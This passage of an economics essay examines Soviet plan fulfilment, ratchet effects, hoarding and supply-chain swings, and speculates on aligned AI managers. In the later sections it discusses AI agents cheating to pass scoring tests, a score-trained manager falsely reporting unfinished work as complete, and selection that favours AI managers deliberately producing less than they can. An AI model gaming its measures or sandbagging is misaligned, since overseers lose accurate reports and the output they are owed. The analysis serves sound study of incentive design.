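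### Meeting the target without lying

Some managers met their targets with goods that existed but were of little use. In 1960 the city of Cheliabinsk completed more than half of its annual housing plan in December. In the last days of the year, city leaders accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished although they lacked floors, plaster, water and heating, and some had no roof. Harrison classes this false report as fraud, although the buildings were real. Repairing the housing added the year before had cost 11 million rubles.

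Managers could often meet a target without lying, by putting effort into whatever it measured and neglecting the rest. *Prices, Planners, and Producers* (Harrison, 1998) calls this fulfilling the plan to the letter. *Russia*, a 1960s report in Time magazine, illustrates it with a nail factory that makes only tiny nails if the ministry counts them and only huge ones if it weighs them. That factory may never have existed, but the economist Alec Nove reported that Soviet sheet glass was too heavy when its target was in tons.

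Targets in rubles avoided the choice between number and weight but gave factories other ways to overstate their output. A factory could have met a target in current prices by raising its prices, so planners valued output at the "unchanged" prices of 1926/27. Many products had not existed in that year, and until a reform in 1935 the factory itself set their prices, usually based on its costs when it first began to make them.

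Suppose the pump factory introduces a new model. The first few cost 900 rubles each to make, so the factory enters 900 as the unchanged price. A year later the new pump costs only 450 rubles to make, the same as the old one, but it still counts for 900 towards the target while the old one counts for 450. The factory gets twice as much credit for the same spending, even if the new pump is no better. The CIA concluded that price rises disguised as new products, together with double counting, inflated official figures for Soviet growth.

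Quality was hard to include in any target. A buyer can check a machine's size or voltage on delivery, but its durability and fuel use become clear only after months of operation. Harrison notes that Soviet product records often left out such characteristics. Buyers had to accept whatever they could get, so they could not punish a factory for poor quality by buying from another.

A better choice of measure would have helped only to a degree. Soviet industry soon made tens of thousands of products, and Harrison notes that planners could keep track of only a few basic ones, such as coal and steel, in physical units. They had to add many of the others together in rubles, and the total left out much of what mattered to buyers. Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Russia* (2017) attributes all the system's failings to planners needing far more information than they could handle, even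 with computers, whereas Harrison emphasises producers who wanted to be paid without too much effort. Loyal managers would have changed rather little if the first view is right, but a great deal if the second is. The economic theory of incentives helps separate these two claims.

### Why rewarding one task can harm another

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) ask why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure some of what their workers do. They start by observing that most jobs involve several tasks, and that rewarding one task affects how workers divide their time among all of them.

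In Holmstrom and Milgrom's simplest model, an agent divides effort between a task that the principal can measure and one that it cannot. An hour on either task is equally tiring. The agent is willing to work up to a certain number of hours for a fixed wage, and doesn't mind how the principal divides them between the tasks. If the agent neglects the unmeasured task, the work is worth nothing. They prove that in this case the best contract doesn't reward measured performance.

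Invented numbers for the pump factory can illustrate the result. Its manager will willingly work 40 hours a week, divided between quantity (raising the number of pumps, which the ministry can count) and quality (making sure that they work, which it can't observe). Suppose the value of the week's pumps is the square root of the product of the hours spent on each. If the manager earns a fixed wage, the ministry can ask for 20 hours on each, and the value is 20. If the ministry then adds even a small bonus per pump, only the hours spent on quantity earn the manager extra money. The manager may now work 45 hours, but spends them all on quantity, so the value falls to zero.

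The collapse is so complete because the two kinds of work are perfect substitutes in this example. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general rule. If the agent is indifferent to risk, the best reward *b* for each extra hour on the measured task is

*b* = *v* − *k* × *u*.

Here *v* is the value to the principal of that hour, *u* is the value of an hour on the unmeasured task, and *k* is the number of hours the unmeasured task loses for each hour the measured task gains. If *v* is 10, *u* is 8 and *k* is one half, the reward should be 6 instead of 10. If the two tasks help each other, *k* is negative and the reward should be more than 10. In the simplest model *k* is 1, and when time is divided in the best way an extra hour is worth the same on either task, so the reward is zero.

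Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that manufacturers use piece rates fairly rarely, and often check quality carefully when they do. Soviet planners, by contrast, tied up to half a director's salary to measured output and had little means of checking anything else. By their argument, this would damage quality even if managers never falsified a figure.

If the agent shares exactly the principal's objective, the model gives the best possible outcome with no performance pay. The manager of the pump factory would then choose to spend 20 hours on each task without a bonus or an instruction. So the theory supports a strong claim for aligned AI managers, provided they know the objective.

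### Aligned AI managers in the same posts

An aligned AI manager running tank factory no. 255 would have had no bonus to lose. On 31 August it would have reported that the August plan was unfinished and needed another two weeks. The output would still have been two weeks late, but Moscow could have told whoever was waiting for it. The provincial party secretary might still have wanted to hide the delay. He could have asked the AI to delay the report or tried to have the AI replaced, but unlike the director, the AI would not have shared his interest in a good reputation.

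Replacing the buyer with an aligned AI would also stop many frauds. The potato scheme needed the buying office to issue false receipts, and the circular sales in Riazan needed farms, shops and accountants to tell the same story. An aligned AI at any necessary step would refuse to sign. But one refusal isn't always enough. Evtiukhin, who worked for the buying office, told the truth, and 60 people contradicted him. An honest AI in his position would need a way to reach the planner that local leaders couldn't block, and the planner would have to believe it over the others.

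If AI managers filled every post from the farm to the regional office, and all shared the planner's goal, nobody in the chain would have a reason to start the fraud or join it. They would have to share the planner's goal, and not just one another's. Gorlizki remarks that people whose interests are perfectly aligned hardly need trust and at most need to coordinate. Copies of an AI that was faithful to Larionov would therefore be as cohesive as his circle from the first day, without a decade of shared favours. Harrison infers from the trial records that large rings of human conspirators were easier to detect because more people might betray them, a weakness that copies with a common loyalty would not have.

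The effect on gaming would be less uniform. An aligned manager would not ship pumps without seals or hand over flats without roofs, because these obviously defeat the purpose. Nor would it enter an inflated price for a new model. But suppose the ministry tells the manager only to produce pumps worth a million rubles at fixed prices. The manager can tell that the ruble total is not the real goal, but not whether farmers need many small pumps or a few large ones. If it has the time and authority, it can ask the farms. Otherwise it has little to go on except the ruble total, and even a loyal manager may produce the wrong pumps. A director who cared only about the bonus would have done the same, so Merchants and Mechanics' explanation is still relevant here.

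If developers can express the ministry's goal only as a score and train the AI to raise that score, they may also get a manager aligned to the measured target instead of the goal. Such a manager would have a strong incentive to count unfinished flats as finished. Some current AI agents do cheat to pass the tests used to score them.

Honest reports help only if the planner can act on them. In January 1959 an aligned manager in Riazan would have told Moscow that 150,000 tons of meat was impossible without destroying the region's herds. A planner able to lower the target would have gained a great deal from knowing this. Khrushchev had political reasons not to lower it, since he had promised to overtake the United States and was presenting Riazan as the example to follow. Harrison points out that if a leader will not admit a mistake in the plan, false reports can be better than real fulfilment.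 Riazan could have met more of its pledge honestly by slaughtering more animals, but that would have left less meat for later years.

This complicates the claim that shared goals remove the motive for false reports. If a manager wanted people to have enough meat, as the planner did, but expected Moscow to respond to the truth by ordering the herds slaughtered, that shared goal would have given the manager a reason to lie. The theory of teams avoids this problem by assuming that everyone has the same beliefs as well as the same interests. Where an AI manager's beliefs differ from the planner's, developers would have to train it to report honestly even when it thinks the planner will use the report badly. The ministry would then have accurate figures, but the herds' survival would depend on whether it was willing to change the plan.

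## Targets that rise with output

A ministry can also use accurate figures to see how much more it could ask for. If the pump factory makes 320 pumps in a month against a target of 300, the ministry will probably raise the target, so a manager who expects this may stop at 302. This is called the ratchet effect. Unlike with a false report, an inspector would find nothing wrong, because the factory did make 302 pumps.

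### What an extra pump earns

*The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) describes the use of current results to set future targets as almost universal in economic planning. In its model, a manager weighs a higher bonus today against harder targets later.

In a simple version, the ministry pays a bonus *b* for each unit above the target and adds a share *L* of any excess to the next target. Suppose *b* is 10 rubles, *L* is 0.4 and the ministry revises the target once a year. The manager makes one extra pump this year and leaves output in all later years unchanged. The extra pump earns 10 rubles now, but it raises next year's target by 0.4 pumps, which costs the manager 4 rubles. The factory then beats that target by a smaller margin, so the ministry adds less to the next one. In the following year, the target is only 0.24 pumps higher than it would have been, which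 costs 2.40 rubles, and the difference keeps shrinking by 40% a year. Over all later years, these costs add up to exactly 10 rubles.

The bonus is therefore like an interest-free loan. The manager eventually pays it all back through smaller bonuses, and gains only by having the money earlier. If *r* is the interest rate per period, the repayments are worth, in today's money,

*bL*/(1 + *r*) + *bL*(1 − *L*)/(1 + *r*)² + *bL*(1 − *L*)²/(1 + *r*)³ + … = *bL*/(*r* + *L*).

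Subtracting this from *b* gives the manager's effective reward for an extra unit:

*b* − *bL*/(*r* + *L*) = *b* × *r*/(*r* + *L*).

With an interest rate of 0.1 and a share of 0.4, this is a fifth of *b*, so only 2 of the 10 rubles still motivate the manager. If the effort needed for each further pump rises steadily, a manager who would have made 50 extra pumps under a fixed target will make 10. More frequent revisions weaken the incentive further. If the ministry revised the target every month by the same rule, *r* would be about 0.008 and only 2% of the bonus would still motivate the manager.

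### A bonus for honest promises

In 1971 the Soviet government began introducing a bonus scheme meant to make managers reveal what their factories could produce. Weitzman's analysis of the scheme, *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), separates two problems. Before the year starts, a manager understates capacity to get an easy target, which is the problem the scheme mainly addressed. During the year, the manager holds back output to keep the next target low.

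Weitzman objects to abolishing targets and paying for whatever the factory makes, because planners need to know in advance who will produce what. If the pump factory unexpectedly makes 20 extra motors, they may be of little use to anyone, but a shortage of 20 can stop an assembly line.

Under the scheme, the ministry first proposed a tentative target, a bonus for meeting it and three rates. The factory then chose its own target, and the planned bonus rose or fell with it at the first rate. At the end of the year the ministry added a smaller amount for each unit above the chosen target, or subtracted a larger amount for each unit below it.

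Suppose the tentative target is 80 units with a bonus of 40, and the rates are 0.5 for each unit promised, 0.3 for each unit of excess and 0.8 for each unit of shortfall. The factory can make exactly 100 units, and does.

| Promise | Bonus for the promise | Adjustment for making 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | +6 | 46 |
| 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 120 | 60 | −16 | 44 |

The bonus is largest when the promise is honest, meaning equal to capacity. Below capacity, raising the promise by one unit adds 0.5 to the planned bonus and removes only 0.3 of the payment for output above the promise. Above capacity, it still adds 0.5, but the resulting shortfall reduces the bonus by 0.8. The result holds whenever the rate for promises lies between the rates for excess output and shortfalls, and Soviet instructions required gaps of at least 30% on either side.

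Managers usually don't know exactly how much they can make. Weitzman shows that a manager who wants the highest average bonus will then choose a target so that the chance of reaching it equals the shortfall rate minus the promise rate, divided by the shortfall rate minus the excess rate. Here that chance is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. If every output between 80 and 120 is equally likely, the manager chooses a target of 96.

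All this assumes the manager thinks only about the current year. Suppose the ministry takes this year's promise as next year's tentative target and again attaches a bonus of 40 to it. A manager who promises and makes 100 in both years receives 50 and then 40, a total of 90. A manager who promises 80 this year but makes 100 receives 46. Next year the tentative target is still 80, so honestly promising 100 earns a bonus of 50, for a total of 96. Each unit by which the manager understates this year's promise lowers this year's bonus by 0.2 and raises next year's by 0.5.

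Weitzman left this problem out of his formal model but warned that the reform had not removed it. He thought the reform made it much less acute, because planners were supposed to fix the tentative targets and rates for five years at a time. But a long interval can also lead managers to hold back output mainly in one year. If output in the last year of a plan sets the tentative target for the next five, a manager who promises and makes 80 in that year loses 10, then gains 10 in each of the following five years. Weitzman also noted that the authorities had sometimes altered earlier bonus schemes to even out payments between factories, and he didn't yet know whether they would alter this one too.

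### A planner who learns from results

In Weitzman's 1980 model the ministry follows a fixed rule for raising the target, but a real ministry can choose new terms each year using what it has learned. In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) analysed this case as a two-period game. The planner doesn't know whether a factory is efficient. It offers a fixed payment or charge plus a bonus per unit, observes the output, then makes a new offer. It wants to leave the factory as little surplus as possible, because money paid to factories has a cost elsewhere.

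A simple example with invented numbers uses their cost function. Making *y* units costs an efficient factory *y*²/200 in effort and other expenses, and an inefficient one *y*²/160. If the bonus is 1 per unit, the efficient factory does best in a single year by making 100 units, and the inefficient one by making 80. The inefficient factory then has 40 left after its costs, so the planner can charge a fixed 40 and still keep it running. An efficient factory that makes 100 units has 50 left after its costs and keeps 10 after the charge.

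But if the factory makes 100 units, it shows the planner that it is efficient, and next year the charge will be 50. If it makes 80, it keeps 8 this year and can keep 10 next year. For a factory that values next year's money at 90% of this year's, revealing its efficiency is worth a total of 10 and hiding it is worth 17. To make hiding unattractive, the planner would have to offer a first-year bonus of more than 2.1 per unit, about twice as much as before.

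Freixas and colleagues show that the planner may prefer to pay for this information, or to let efficient factories conceal their efficiency for a year. Sometimes its best choice is to offer first-year terms so poor that only efficient factories operate, even though it would want inefficient ones to operate too if there were only one year.

The planner could do at least as well by committing to future terms at the start, since it could commit to what it would have done anyway. Freixas and colleagues suggest several reasons why planners don't. Long-term plans for many factories take a lot of work to write, and new information keeps arriving. Nobody can stop a planner from changing the terms later, and a successor may not feel bound by them. The same commitment problem arises when a ministry promises not to rescue a loss-making factory.

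*Turning the Ratchet* (2024) finds that a principal who can commit for only one period at a time can ease the problem by contracting with many agents at once, because this can give each agent more reason to reveal what they know.

The ratchet effect can arise even if the manager starts with no private information. In Bhaskar (2014), *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, a firm installs new equipment, and neither the firm nor the worker knows how hard it is to use. The firm sees output but not effort. If the worker slacks, output is low and the firm concludes that the equipment is difficult, so it offers better terms next time. The worker knows that low effort was part of the cause, and can earn those terms easily.

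The firm could discourage slacking by paying much more for high output, but Bhaskar shows that this may tempt the worker to do more than the firm wants. Very high output would make the job look easy and worsen the firm's next offer, but the worker can quit if that offer is too low. In his basic model, no first-period contract can get the worker to choose a definite level of effort between the minimum and the maximum. A long-term contract that binds both sides solves the problem.

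### Evidence from modern firms

People have long described workers holding back effort. One worker in a 1931 study of American workplaces advised others "never to work at anything like full capacity". The lost output is harder to measure because firms rarely change how they set targets without changing other things too.

*Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field* (Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete, 2025) uses a reorganisation at CCU, the largest drinks company in Chile. About half of a CCU salesperson's pay depended on monthly sales relative to a goal. In the beer and soft drink divisions, supervisors set the goals as they saw fit. On average, when a salesperson beat a goal by 10%, the next goal was about 6% higher than it would otherwise have been, but some supervisors hardly raised goals at all and others raised them by almost the full 10%. In August 2016 the company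 moved these roughly 320 salespeople into a central sales division that set everyone's goals by a published formula.

Sales rose most after the change among people whose supervisors had ratcheted most. The researchers estimate that reducing ratcheting by one standard deviation raised sales by 19%, and that removing it entirely would have raised them by 34% to 39%. They regard the second estimate as an upper limit because a firm would have to promise never to use past sales to set targets.

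Besides changing the goals, the reorganisation gave about half of the salespeople a new supervisor that month. Bojilov and colleagues found no similar pattern among staff who had been in the central division all along, and adjusting for supervisors' answers to a survey about the merger barely changed their estimates. But when they compared supervisors before the merger, salespeople who faced more ratcheting did not sell significantly less. The 19% estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the merger had no other effect that was larger in the teams with the most ratcheting.

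The new formula also kept the ratchet. It set each goal at 25% of last month's sales, 15% and 10% of sales in the two months before that, and 50% of sales in the same month a year earlier. These shares add up to 100%, so every extra peso of sales still raised later goals by a peso in total, though half of the increase came a year later. If the change in goal-setting did cause the rise in sales, salespeople may have been responding mostly to the delay. They still slowed down near their goals. Their daily sales were 12% lower after they reached 90% of the month's goal than when they were below 80%, and 27% lower after they passed 120%. Some of the slowdown beyond 120% may have occurred because commission stopped rising at 125%.

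*Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2023) reports a randomised experiment that found almost no ratchet effect. A firm paid warehouse workers for their speed relative to a target rate, and for some of 1,294 new workers it used current speed to set later targets. These workers slowed down by 0.1%, which was not statistically significant, although a model of fully rational workers predicted at least 5.5%. In a second experiment, which lasted ten months, the slowdown was 1%.

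The workers seem not to have noticed the incentive to hold back. When the researchers gave the same workforce an online task with a similar scheme, 19% mentioned the effect on later pay when they described the best strategy. In a simplified version, 44% did, and they held back much more. Workers who did better on a short test of careful reasoning also held back more. A capable AI manager with aims of its own would probably understand a complicated bonus scheme better than most people do, so a ministry could not rely on confusion to keep it working hard.

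Senior managers presumably understand their targets, but they may not suffer from the ratchet either. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2024) used nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019 and found, as earlier studies had, that firms raised targets after good results. But managers who had done well described their next targets as easier than before. The increases were apparently smaller than the improvement in what the managers could achieve, so success left them better off. The pattern was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible. The surveys measured how hard targets felt, not how much managers produced, but they suggest that a rising target need not punish good work.

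### Targets for an aligned AI manager

An aligned AI manager has no bonus to protect and doesn't mind a harder target. In the example based on Freixas and colleagues, the factory hides its efficiency to keep a surplus of 10 next year. An aligned manager counts that surplus only as part of the planner's total, so it has no reason to hide the factory's efficiency and makes 100 units in the first year. The planner still can't commit to future terms, but this no longer does any harm. Commitment alone solves the problem less reliably. In Weitzman's 1980 model, the ministry keeps to a fixed rule, but a manager who works for the bonus still holds back because the rule raises the target after a good result.

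Raising the target then becomes a way of learning from results. Suppose the ministry's uncertainty about the factory's normal monthly output has a variance of 400, and luck adds a variance of 600 to any month's result. If both are normally distributed, the best estimate moves 400/(400 + 600), or 0.4, of the way to the latest result. The same share took away four fifths of the human manager's incentive, but for the aligned manager it is the right weight to put on the new evidence.

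The manager can also improve on that estimate by explaining the result. If the factory made 320 pumps because it used up castings left over from the month before, the manager can say so, and the ministry can leave the target at 300. If the higher figure came from running the furnaces without maintenance, the manager can report what the factory could sustain. Bhaskar's problem also becomes easier to solve, because the manager reports how hard the factory tried. The manager and the ministry still don't know how difficult the new equipment is, but both learn from the same evidence.

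The 1971 scheme would still be partly useful to such a manager. Weitzman recommends setting the three rates in proportion to the value of a promised unit, the value of an unexpected one and the cost of a missing one. An aligned manager doesn't need the payments, but it needs those three amounts to decide how cautious its promise should be. If a missing motor stops an assembly line and an extra one only sits in a warehouse, the manager should promise a figure that the factory will almost certainly reach.

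A badly designed rule could still make a loyal manager produce less than it can. If the ministry automatically raises the target after one lucky month and then sends the factory copper that others need more, the manager might serve the ministry better by making fewer pumps. If somebody at the ministry can override the rule, the manager would do better still to make the pumps and ask for less copper.

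### Selecting managers by their scores

The effect could return if a ministry used scores against target to decide which AI instances to keep, even if no instance wanted a bonus or more copies of itself. No experiment described here has tested this argument directly.

Suppose each factory can make between 90 and 110 pumps a month, depending on luck, and the ministry moves the target 40 percent of the way toward actual output each month. Each new manager starts with a target of 90. One kind of manager always makes as many pumps as possible, so its target soon hovers around 100 and it then misses the target in about half of all months. Another kind stops at 90, perhaps because its notes from an earlier job include an overcautious rule about furnace wear, so its target stays at 90 and it always meets it.

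If the ministry ranks managers by how often they met their targets, the second kind will nearly always rank higher, although it makes 10% fewer pumps. If one manager in a hundred is of this restrained kind, and every year the ministry replaces the lower half of the ranking with copies of the upper half, the number of restrained managers roughly doubles each time, and after seven years they run all the factories. Giving more computing power to managers with better records would favour restrained managers in the same way.

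This can happen only if the instances differ in something that the ministry copies, such as their stored notes, their instructions or the results of further training. Otherwise, copying the best scorer changes nothing. The score must also cover enough time for the target to rise in response to output. A ministry that judged managers on a single month would favour those that beat the current target by the most, and so would select for full effort. Similarly, retraining would teach restraint only if it rewarded low output now when the score improved months later.

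Whether agents are pushed to work more or less also depends on what good results bring them. *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal* (2022) describes a simulation in which agents learned by trial and error how hard to work for a principal who paid more to those it judged more able. When effort was hard for the principal to observe, the less able agents worked harder early on to look more able, and the others then worked harder too. Output rose while wages stayed about the same. The simulation shows that learning agents can come to manage a principal's impression of them. Here they did so by working harder, because the principal rewarded those who looked able, whereas rising targets would push them to work less.

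Experiments on current language models give some idea of which routes to restraint are plausible. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, identified which outcomes each of seven models preferred, then promised a preferred or a less preferred outcome if the model's essay, translation or other text won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome had been promised chose the text written for the preferred one 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Text written under a direct instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, similarly found that wording about incentives in a prompt had no detectable effect on whether two models completed 60 tasks.

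These models therefore don't seem to work harder for a promised reward, so they are less likely to hold back deliberately to earn later rewards. Selection could still favour restraint, because it acts on what instances do, whatever their reasons. These models can also hold back. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) reports that all seven open-weight models it tested (models anyone can download and run) underperformed selectively when told to.

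Developers already have reasons to tie resources to results. Su proposes giving long-lived AI agents better models, more computing power and wider authority based on their verified records. In Su's experiment, letting the system allocate more resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at almost five times the cost. That gain came from the extra resources, and the tasks had no targets that rose with past output. Verification alone would not prevent the problem in the pump factories, because the restrained manager really does make 90 pumps and meet its target.

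The ministry could avoid it by ranking managers on the number of working pumps, adjusted for equipment and supplies, and using the moving target only for planning. Comparing similar factories would also expose a restrained manager, as long as some of the others were working at full capacity. Bhaskar notes that this remedy often fails with people, because workers punish colleagues who produce too much. It would fail with copies of one restrained manager even without such pressure, since they would all stop at 90. For this comparison to work, the ministry would need at least a few factories run by managers it had not chosen for how well they met their targets.

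## Hoarded stocks and over-ordering

Soviet factory managers often tried to keep more materials, machines and workers than their current work required. According to the Marxist writer Tony Cliff, the central authorities set each factory's output target as high as they could and estimated its needs as low as they could, while the manager argued or cheated to get a margin of safety. Managers also held on to obsolete machines in case they needed them to fulfil the plan. The hidden reserves in Harrison's fraud cases also included workers and land.

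Factories also employed supply fixers called *tolkachi*, or "pushers". A tolkach used personal connections to get materials, and sometimes persuaded officials to lower a target. By 1937 tolkachi had become important go-betweens for factories and the commissariats, as ministries were then called.

The pump factory's stock of copper wire may be sensible insurance against late deliveries, but it can also leave another factory's assembly line without wire. An aligned AI manager would hand over any wire the other factory needed more and keep the rest.

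### What planned economies kept in stock

János Kornai's *Resource-Constrained versus Demand-Constrained Systems* (1979) traced the shortages of materials, labour, housing and consumer goods in socialist economies to common causes. A firm that tries to produce more can run out of resources, customers or money. A socialist firm usually ran out of resources first, so it stocked up on inputs. A firm in a market economy more often runs out of customers, which leaves it with unsold goods and idle capacity. Apricitas' *Capitalism and the Surplus Economy*, an essay on Kornai's ideas, links hoarding to the soft budget constraint, since a factory that expects a bailout has little reason to economise on stocks.

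The contrast shows up in the ratio of input stocks to finished-goods stocks. *Long-term trends in inventory investment in traditional market and post-socialist economies* (Chikán, Kovács and colleagues, 2016) reports that Hungarian manufacturers held 6.1 times as much in inputs as in finished goods in 1980–85. The ratio had fallen to 2.7 by 1991, as planning gave way to markets. Between 1980–85 and 1990, it fell from 4.5 to 2.6 in Poland and from 3.1 to 2.2 in Czechoslovakia.

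Hungary's ratio of input stocks to finished-goods stocks fell mostly because finished goods doubled from 12% to 24% of all stocks, while inputs fell only from 73% to 63%. This fits Kornai's account, because selling had become harder, but it is weaker evidence that factories stopped hoarding inputs.

Large input stocks also occur where no ministry sets targets. *Just-in-Case Inventories* found that manufacturers in developing countries in the 1970s and 1980s held two to three times as much raw material as those in the United States. Borrowing to pay for stocks cost at least twice as much in most of these countries as in the United States, so the firms had good reason to hold less. *Just-in-Case Inventories* attributes the difference mainly to poor infrastructure, ineffective regulation and underdeveloped markets. An aligned AI manager whose factory relied on bad roads would have the same reason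 to hold large stocks.

### How much of a hoard is insurance

An example with invented numbers can separate the two motives. A hundred factories use copper wire, and each one's weekly need varies around the amount it receives with a standard deviation of 10 coils. The variations are independent and normally distributed. Keeping one more coil in reserve costs *h* if the factory turns out not to need it, and being a coil short costs *b*. An extra coil is worth keeping until the chance of running short has fallen to

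*h*/(*h* + *b*).

If a missing coil costs 19 times as much as a spare one, the best reserve leaves a 5% chance of running short. Each factory therefore needs a reserve of 1.65 standard deviations, or 16.5 coils, which adds up to 1,650 coils across all the factories.

Now suppose the managers care only about their own factories, and the state pays nine tenths of the cost of holding stock. A spare coil costs the manager only a tenth of *h*, but a missing one still costs the full *b*, perhaps through a lost bonus. Each manager will then accept only a 0.5% chance of running short, which requires spare stock equal to 2.56 standard deviations. Together, the hundred factories hold 2,560 spare coils.

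Replacing these managers with aligned ones would release 910 coils. The other 1,650 are insurance, which a loyal manager with no other source of wire should keep.

Shared goals might also reduce the need for reserve stock, because one factory's hoarding can cause another factory's delivery to fail. If releasing everyone's surplus made deliveries steadier and lowered the standard deviation to 6, the factories would need only 990 coils. A single aligned manager among self-interested ones would not get this benefit.

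### One reserve for a hundred factories

The factories could save far more by sharing a reserve. The variances of independent needs add, so the total need of a hundred factories has a variance of 100 × 10², or 10,000, and a standard deviation of 100. Covering 1.65 standard deviations then takes 165 coils instead of 1,650. Shortages are also rarer, since the shared reserve runs short in only one week in twenty, while with separate reserves about five factories run short in an average week.

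This works only if the factories report their needs honestly. If each asks for two coils more than it needs, the extra requests total 200 coils, more than the whole reserve. Aligned managers would have no reason to ask for extra.

If delivery from the shared warehouse takes a fortnight, each factory still needs its own stock to cover that time. A compromise is to give each group of ten neighbouring factories its own warehouse, which takes about 520 coils in all. Shared goals don't speed up delivery, so without a warehouse and a way to move the wire, a hundred perfectly loyal managers would still hold 1,650 coils. *Inventories in Developing Countries* estimates that a one-standard-deviation improvement in a country's infrastructure reduces stocks of raw materials by 27% to 47%, with no offsetting rise in suppliers' stocks of finished goods.

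Pooling also saves less when factories run short at the same time. If the correlation between any two factories' needs is 0.2, the shared reserve has to hold about 750 coils. If a failure at one copper mine leaves every factory equally short, pooling saves nothing.

Self-interested firms can also share a reserve. A wholesaler holds stock for many customers and charges them for what they take, which gives them a reason not to ask for too much. Aligned managers could share a reserve without prices, as long as somebody knew where the stock was needed most.

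### Why orders swing more than demand

Factories hoard partly because supply is unreliable, and the way they order can make it less reliable. In the bullwhip effect, swings in orders grow larger from the customer back to the factory. The management researchers Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang identified four causes in 1997: rationing, price changes, batch ordering, and the way each stage uses orders to forecast demand.

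Over-ordering depends most clearly on conflicting aims when supplies are rationed. Suppose three factories need 100 coils each, but the ministry has only 240 and divides them in proportion to requests. If all three ask for what they need, each gets 80. If one asks for 150, it gets about 103 and the others get about 69 each. If all three ask for 150, each gets 80 again, but the ministry now believes they need 450 coils. Three aligned managers would all ask for 100. An aligned manager whose two rivals had each asked for 150 would get only 60 coils by asking for 100. It might therefore inflate its own request to restore an even division, unless it could explain the problem to the ministry.

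A warning of shortage can have a similar effect. *ShortageSim* (2025) simulates a drug market with language models as the buyers. When alerts were issued before a shortage was confirmed, stockpiling more than doubled, while total supply hardly changed.

Price changes cause swings in orders because buyers stock up when a supplier cuts its price. Inside a single hierarchy, aligned managers would have no reason to offer each other temporary discounts, but they might still stock up when an outside supplier offered one.

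Batching orders can be efficient for everyone. If a lorry costs the same whether it is full or nearly empty, a factory may order once a month instead of every week. Its supplier then gets no orders for three weeks and a large order in the fourth. Aligned managers would still want full lorries, but they could announce their orders in advance and stagger them.

Over-ordering can also happen when nobody is trying to gain at anyone else's expense, because suppliers treat orders as forecasts of demand. Suppose a shop sells 10 pumps a week and keeps three weeks' sales in stock or on order. One week it sells 11 and assumes that sales will stay at that level, so it orders 14, which is 11 to replace those it sold and 3 to raise its stock. The depot and the factory follow the same rule. The shop's order has risen by 4, so the depot orders 14 plus 12, or 26. The depot's order has risen by 16, so the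 factory plans to make 26 plus 48, or 74. If the shop sells 11 again the next week, it orders only 11. The depot then cuts its order to 2, and the factory stops production.

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, derive how quickly such swings grow. Suppose each stage keeps *θ* weeks' forecast orders in stock or on order, and each week moves its forecast a share *λ* of the way towards the latest order. If demand varies independently from week to week and stages can return goods, the variance of orders is multiplied at each stage by at least

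1 + 2*θλ* + 2*θ*²*λ*²/(2 − *λ*).

The shop and the depot use a *θ* of 3 and a *λ* of 1, which gives a factor of 25. If they moved their forecasts only a fifth of the way toward the latest demand, the factor would be 2.6. Shorter delivery times also help, because each stage then needs fewer weeks' stock. The factory could also avoid overreacting if it knew that the shop had sold 11 pumps. In team theory, such information is valuable even when everyone is loyal.

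When people place the orders, some of the swings remain even after all four causes are removed. Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue tested this in an experiment published in 2006 and attributed part of what remained to players paying too little attention to goods already on order. *MANGO Arena* (2026) notes that the swings persisted even when players knew the pattern of demand and shared information. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, gave language models the instructions from nine experiments on business decisions, including this one, and the models largely reproduced the effects found in people.

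### AI agents in the Beer Game

Croson and Donohue used a version of the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory form a supply chain. Each week, the first three decide how many cases of beer to order from the next stage up, and the factory decides how many to produce. Long and colleagues gave all four roles to AI agents. An order took a week to reach the supplier, and a delivery arrived two weeks after shipping. Each case in stock cost 0.50 a week, and each case a stage owed its customer cost 1.00. The agents couldn't talk to each other, and only the retailer saw customer demand, which was 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week after that.

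For comparison, Long and colleagues used results from more than 100 Georgia Tech students working in teams. The table gives average costs for the whole chain over 20 weeks.

| Agents | No help | Told current customer demand | Spending limit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,383 | 4,351 | not reported |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,765 | 1,608 | 1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,559 | 1,235 | 1,063 |
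| Small Qwen model | 728 | 678 | 708 | 652 |

The student teams' average cost was 3,207, and the best AI setup's was 80% lower. But a few disastrous games raised the students' average. The median team's cost was 1,735, lower than GPT-5 mini's without help, and the best team's was 696, close to the best AI result. The agents' main advantage was avoiding the worst human outcomes. (Long and colleagues call the Qwen model Qwen-3 4B in their text and Qwen2.5 3B in these results.)

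Information about customer demand helped every model, as the example of the shop and the depot would suggest. Five weeks of past demand with an analysis of how much it varied reduced GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but the stronger models did worse with it than with the current demand figure alone. Telling agents about stocks and goods in transit helped little and often made the swings larger. So if agents use what they learn badly, a free connection between them is worth less than the theory of loyal teams implies.

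The spending limit worked because it stopped an agent that had run out of beer from placing an enormous order, which the agents above it in the supply chain would have mistaken for a rise in demand.

### Different orders in identical games

Long and colleagues also ran the same 25-week game 30 times for each model, with identical customer demand. The Qwen model's costs averaged 1,585 per game but reached 2,847 in its worst game. GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927 and reached 8,644. The retailer's orders varied little between games, but the variation grew towards the factory and over time, which Long and colleagues call the agent bullwhip effect.

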